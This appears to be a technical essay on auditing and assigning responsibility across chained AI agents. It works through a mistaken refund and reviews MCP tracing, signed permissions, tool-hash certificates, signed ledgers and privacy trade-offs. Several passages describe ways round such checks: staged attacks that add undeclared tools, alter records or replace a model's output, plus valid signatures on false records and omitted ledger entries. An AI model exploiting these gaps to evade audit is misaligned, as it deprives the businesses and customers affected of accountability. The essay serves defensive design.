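 "time": "2026-11-16T10:42:07Z",
 "caller": "B, shop-agent 3.2",
 "model": "A, version 2026-09-01",
 "tool": "C, refund_payment 5.1",
 "authorised_by": "E, refund policy 7, limit 500 EUR",
 "prompt": "stored at B, item 4f1c",
 "input": {"order": "10482", "amount_eur": 400},
 "output": {"status": "paid", "transaction": "88213"}}
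```

D's entry for step 3 would have the same `trace_id`, so E could tell this fraud check from the one D ran when the customer bought the machine. The entry should also contain the version of D's agent, the order details that agent received and its full reply. The authorisation field matters because it leads back to E's decision to let the agent pay 400 euros without approval, which failure attribution would miss. The prompt field leads to the text that would show whether the 30-day rule had reached A's model.

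### What MCP carries and what it leaves out

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July specification, defines the standard fields of a message. They cover only some of this record:

| What the record needs | What an MCP exchange carries |
|---|---|
| Shared identifier | An optional field called `traceparent` |
| Authorisation | No standard field in the message; web connections should use a separate authorisation framework |
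| Versions | The protocol version (required); names and versions of the calling and receiving software (optional); no standard field for the model |
| Inputs and outputs | The tool's arguments and result, but not the prompt |
| Time | No standard field |

The July version also removed sessions. Previously, a server could issue a session number that the client repeated in every later request. Each request is now self-contained, and its number only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. C therefore can't use the connection to link two calls to the same run, so the optional `traceparent` field matters more.

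The `traceparent` field comes from W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing trace identifiers between systems. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting traces, has adopted Trace Context. It divides a run into *spans*, each an operation with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that triggered it. `traceparent` contains one identifier for the whole run and another for the calling span. The field's name is fixed in the Model Context Protocol because traces would break if one company used a different one. Cole has proposed reserving the same name in the Agent Client Protocol, a second standard for agents, so that one identifier could pass through both.

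According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now follow a tool call from the host application through the server to whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree. For E to see that tree, C and D would have to forward the trace identifier and send their spans to a system that E can read. The software kits don't do all of this automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* says that the Ruby kit passes the identifier through unchanged but leaves developers to connect it to a tracing system.

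The format of the spans is also unsettled. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, reports that OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP are still at the "Development" stage. It warns that a tool can fail and still return a response that the protocol counts as successful, with the failure marked only inside the result. If D's search for an earlier payment dispute failed in this way, the failure would not appear in a log of protocol errors.

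The July version of MCP deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, through which servers send log messages to clients, but MCP's maintainers promise to keep it working for at least twelve months. According to the proposal to retire it, other logging tools are mature and the feature added more complexity than value. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* lists no replacement within the protocol. C can still log everything, but E has to arrange separately to receive the logs.

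Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, criticises MCP for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is right about logging and partly right about tracing, since MCP standardises how companies pass on an identifier but not what they record under it. The protocol's maintainers list audit trails among the known problems large companies face, and expect to address most of these problems through optional extensions, which C and D could decline to adopt.

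### Whose agent is calling, and within what limits

The optional software name in an MCP request doesn't prove which program sent the request, because the sender fills in the name and the protocol doesn't verify it. Any program could send the name of B's agent. Under the specification, developers should not rely on the name for security decisions.

Access control has improved more than logging. Duraphe describes how companies can now use their existing login systems to decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, and withdraw that access later. This would let E approve its agent's use of the refund tool, but C would also need to know how much the agent may refund and for which orders. A narrower permission could work like this:

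1. When the coffee machine is delivered, ordinary code in E's order system signs a permission for E's agent to refund order 10482, up to 400 euros, within 30 days.
2. B's software attaches the permission to the payment call.
3. C checks E's signature, the order, the amount and the date, and that the caller holds the agent's secret key.
4. C pays or refuses, and stores the permission with the transaction.

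C would have refused the late refund because the permission had expired two weeks earlier. It wouldn't have mattered whether A's model had misread "low risk" or B's software had dropped the rule. But this works only if E writes the permission narrowly and C is willing to check it. The token at PocketOS was valid and belonged to the right customer, but it also allowed the agent to delete the database.

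Permissions should also shrink when one agent passes work to another. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal from the Kubernetes software community, would send the trace with the identifier of the user who delegated authority. This would help E find out who authorised an action, but the identifier would not limit the agent's permissions. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that MCP's August roadmap made agent identity one of five priorities, so the standard way of handling it may change.

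### Binding an agent to its declared tools

Zhou proposes certificates that set limits and also become invalid when an agent's tools change. They rely on a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. The scheme works as follows:

1. A person or organisation signs a certificate for the agent. It names the model, sets limits and contains a hash of the full list of tools.
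2. Before each call, a checking program computes the hash of the agent's current tools. If the two hashes differ, it refuses access until someone issues a new certificate.
3. The program also checks the signatures, the limits and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. An agent may issue a certificate to another agent, but only with equal or tighter limits and less scope for further delegation.
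4. After an exchange, both sides sign a record with hashes of the input and output, the model version and a hash of the previous record. A shared ledger stores these records.
5. In a dispute, the parties produce the original texts, and an investigator compares them with the hashes. The investigator can also rerun the model and compare its output with the original.

If B's software added an unapproved parcel-tracking tool, step 2 would block the agent's next call. The scheme would not have stopped the 400-euro refund, because every tool involved was on the list.

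Zhou built the scheme and tested it on a research assistant made of five Claude-based agents. The checks and records added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, and 90 ordinary runs produced no false alarms. Zhou then staged seven attacks, such as adding an undeclared tool or altering a stored record. The scheme detected all seven, while OpenTelemetry and OAuth, a common standard for access permissions, detected none.

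The low overhead is a useful result, but the perfect detection score is less impressive because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences, and each attack broke a rule that the scheme checks. For attacks that hide instructions in a tool's reply, the scheme could only help to trace them afterwards.

In one of the seven attacks, an agent with a valid certificate replaced its model's output with an attacker's text. The check reran the model and required a character match of at least 0.85 between the agent's reply and the rerun. The attacker's text scored 0.00 and failed. But the same threshold would probably flag some honest replies too, because honest reruns of Claude Sonnet 4, the model this agent declared, matched only 0.823 on average in Zhou's other measurements.

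Another weakness is that when a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only public details such as the name, version and interface description. D could change how its agent scores fraud without changing any of these details, and E's certificate would remain valid. Zhou suggests rerunning the agent to catch such changes, but that requires D's cooperation.

### Why a valid signature can accompany a false record

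Comparing B's log with D's can show that B's software shortened D's reply, and a signature from D would let E prove what D sent. Both sides must sign Zhou's records, so B could not later deny receiving the full reply.

The signature would be just as valid if D's agent had never checked anything. It shows that someone with D's key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. Zhou makes the same point about a compromised agent, which could run a different model, sign the result and pass every signature check. An attacker who stole D's key could also produce signatures that pass.

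Special hardware can give stronger proof of which program ran, but most companies that host models don't offer it. A mathematical proof can also show that a particular model produced a particular output, but it takes about 120 seconds for a small model, according to Zhou. Either method could establish that D's declared program produced "low risk", but not that B's software had sent D the right order or that a fraud score was a good reason to pay.

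Zhou's ledger doesn't guarantee that the records are complete. If someone deletes a record from the middle, the gap is visible because the next record still contains the deleted record's hash, but a record that was never added leaves no gap. Zhou's prototype trusts a single operator, such as the deployer, to add every record in the right order. In a dispute over the refund, that operator would be E, which has 400 euros at stake. Zhou suggests having several operators approve each entry or letting outsiders monitor the ledger, though this would add delay or complexity.

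If just the exchange between B and D is missing, an auditor can't connect anything that depended on D's reply with the customer's original message. Even if E signed every record it has, it couldn't show why C received the payment request.

### From records to shares of responsibility

Hu and colleagues want records that also help to divide responsibility. Their measure of causal contribution, κ, and their condition that a party could have foreseen the harm are parts of a longer procedure, which they call explicit provenance. For the refund, it would work roughly like this:

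1. Before launch, the companies list who is behind each component and which components depend on which others.
2. Each company writes down its duties, their limits and when it must step in. D would state that it doesn't check return periods.
3. During a run, a monitoring program converts each step into a common format and estimates the risk of failure, so that E can stop the run before C pays.
4. After a harm, investigators estimate each company's contribution, consider what it could have foreseen and score its responsibility under headings such as regulation, standards and professional practice.
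5. Over many runs, E looks for gradual harms that no single trace reveals.

The second step would probably have helped most. If D's statement had been part of the agreement, B would have had good reason to build a separate check of the delivery date.

The fourth step combines the scores as

ρ = Σₖ wₖRₖ,

where ρ is a company's share of responsibility, Rₖ is its score under heading k and wₖ is the weight of that heading. The weights add up to 1. Suppose investigators give B 0.7 for standards and 0.1 for practice. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B's share is 0.46, or 184 euros if the companies divide the loss accordingly. With the weights reversed, it is 0.34, or 136 euros. B and E would each prefer different weights, so they need to agree on them before anything goes wrong.

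Hu and colleagues accept that companies will contest the weights, and argue that openly stated weights are better than hidden ones. That seems right, but they give no formula for turning κ into the scores and leave much of that step to human judgement, so the final number could look more precise than it is.

The experiments tested only the monitoring in step 3. One set of tasks, TAU2Bench, involved customer-service agents. The program sorted the early parts of runs into 20 states, each with an estimated risk that the run was about to fail. Greeting a customer and looking up their identity had a risk of 0.031, while repeated lookups in the middle of a conversation had a risk of 0.357.

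Another warning state, with a risk of 0.337, included cases where the agent refused a request that broke policy. E wants its agent to refuse late refunds, so it would have to check what "failure" means before letting such a monitor interrupt the agent. Hu and colleagues also used warning states from web-browsing runs to illustrate how to assign responsibility to a skill developer and a platform operator, but these were their own interpretations, and no companies disputed the result.

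They also discuss the objection that keeping such records favours large companies. They reply that lack of trust holds back the use of agents more than the cost of records does. Even if this is true of the market as a whole, a small supplier such as D would still have to pay for the record-keeping.

### An audit trail can expose the people in it

The records that make an agent's actions traceable can reveal private information about the people it deals with. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent. Someone must be able to audit it in case it makes a catastrophic error, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. The trace of the refund could be just as sensitive if the customer had said she was returning the machine because of debt or illness.

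They suggest several compromises and would judge each by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. Zhou's scheme implements two of these compromises, selective disclosure and storing hashes.

| Compromise | How it could work for the refund | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with different access | Staff see tool names and times; only an investigator can open the prompts | E must decide who may open them and when |
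| Hashes in the shared ledger | Each company keeps its own texts and shares only fingerprints | A hash can't restore a text that a company has deleted |
| Selective disclosure | D proves that its certificate is valid without revealing all its tools | The check takes about 14 milliseconds instead of 0.1 |
| Retention rules | E deletes routine texts early and keeps those from disputed runs | A complaint may arrive after the deletion |

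The first compromise is fairly easy with MCP over the web, because the tool's name is now sent in a header, outside the message body. A gateway can log that an agent called `refund_payment` without reading the customer's details.

Hashes give less protection when the original text is easy to guess. If D's agent can return only "low risk", "medium risk" or "high risk", anyone who can read the ledger can hash all three and see which hash matches. Zhou's formula has this weakness because it hashes the text alone. Adding a secret random string to each text before hashing would prevent this, but the companies would have to keep the strings for as long as they might need to prove what the texts were.

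Selective disclosure, in Zhou's version, protects the certificate but not the conversation, so it is more useful for D's trade secrets than for the customer's privacy. Passing on a user's identifier, as in the Kubernetes proposal, could worsen privacy by letting every company in the chain recognise the same person. E could reduce this risk by sending a code that only E can link to a name.

### Who would have to take part

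| Remedy | Problems it addresses | Who must adopt it | Trials between companies with opposed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier and trace format | Traceability; helps E find the inputs for a replay | B, C, D and the companies they call | No trial in MCP's specification or release posts |
| Narrow, signed permissions | Accountability and compliance | E and C, with B passing them on | Ordinary tokens are in daily use between companies, but PocketOS's was too broad |
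| Certificates and a signed ledger | Traceability and accountability; transparency about declared tools | Everyone in the chain, plus an operator they all trust | None; Zhou controlled the whole test system |
| Explicit provenance | Accountability, traceability and some transparency | Every supplier and E, before launch | None; Hu and colleagues used benchmark runs |
| Privacy measures | Compliance with data protection law | Whoever stores or shares the records | None; Jenkins and colleagues made proposals, and Zhou measured speed |

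None of these remedies makes A's hosted model give the same output twice, although E can learn what to replay from a record of the model version and inputs.

The permission is the easiest remedy to introduce because only E and C have to agree on what it means. A signed ledger also needs the cooperation of D, whose incentives are mixed. D's signature protects it when B's software has shortened an accurate reply, but is evidence against it when the fraud check was careless. A company that expects to be at fault has a reason to stay out of the ledger or record as little as possible.

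A realistic trial would reproduce this conflict. Separate companies would run the parts of one system, with money depending on the outcome. The researchers would secretly plant a fault in one part, and each company would choose which records to hand over. An arbitrator would then try to find the fault, once with ordinary logs and once with the signed records.
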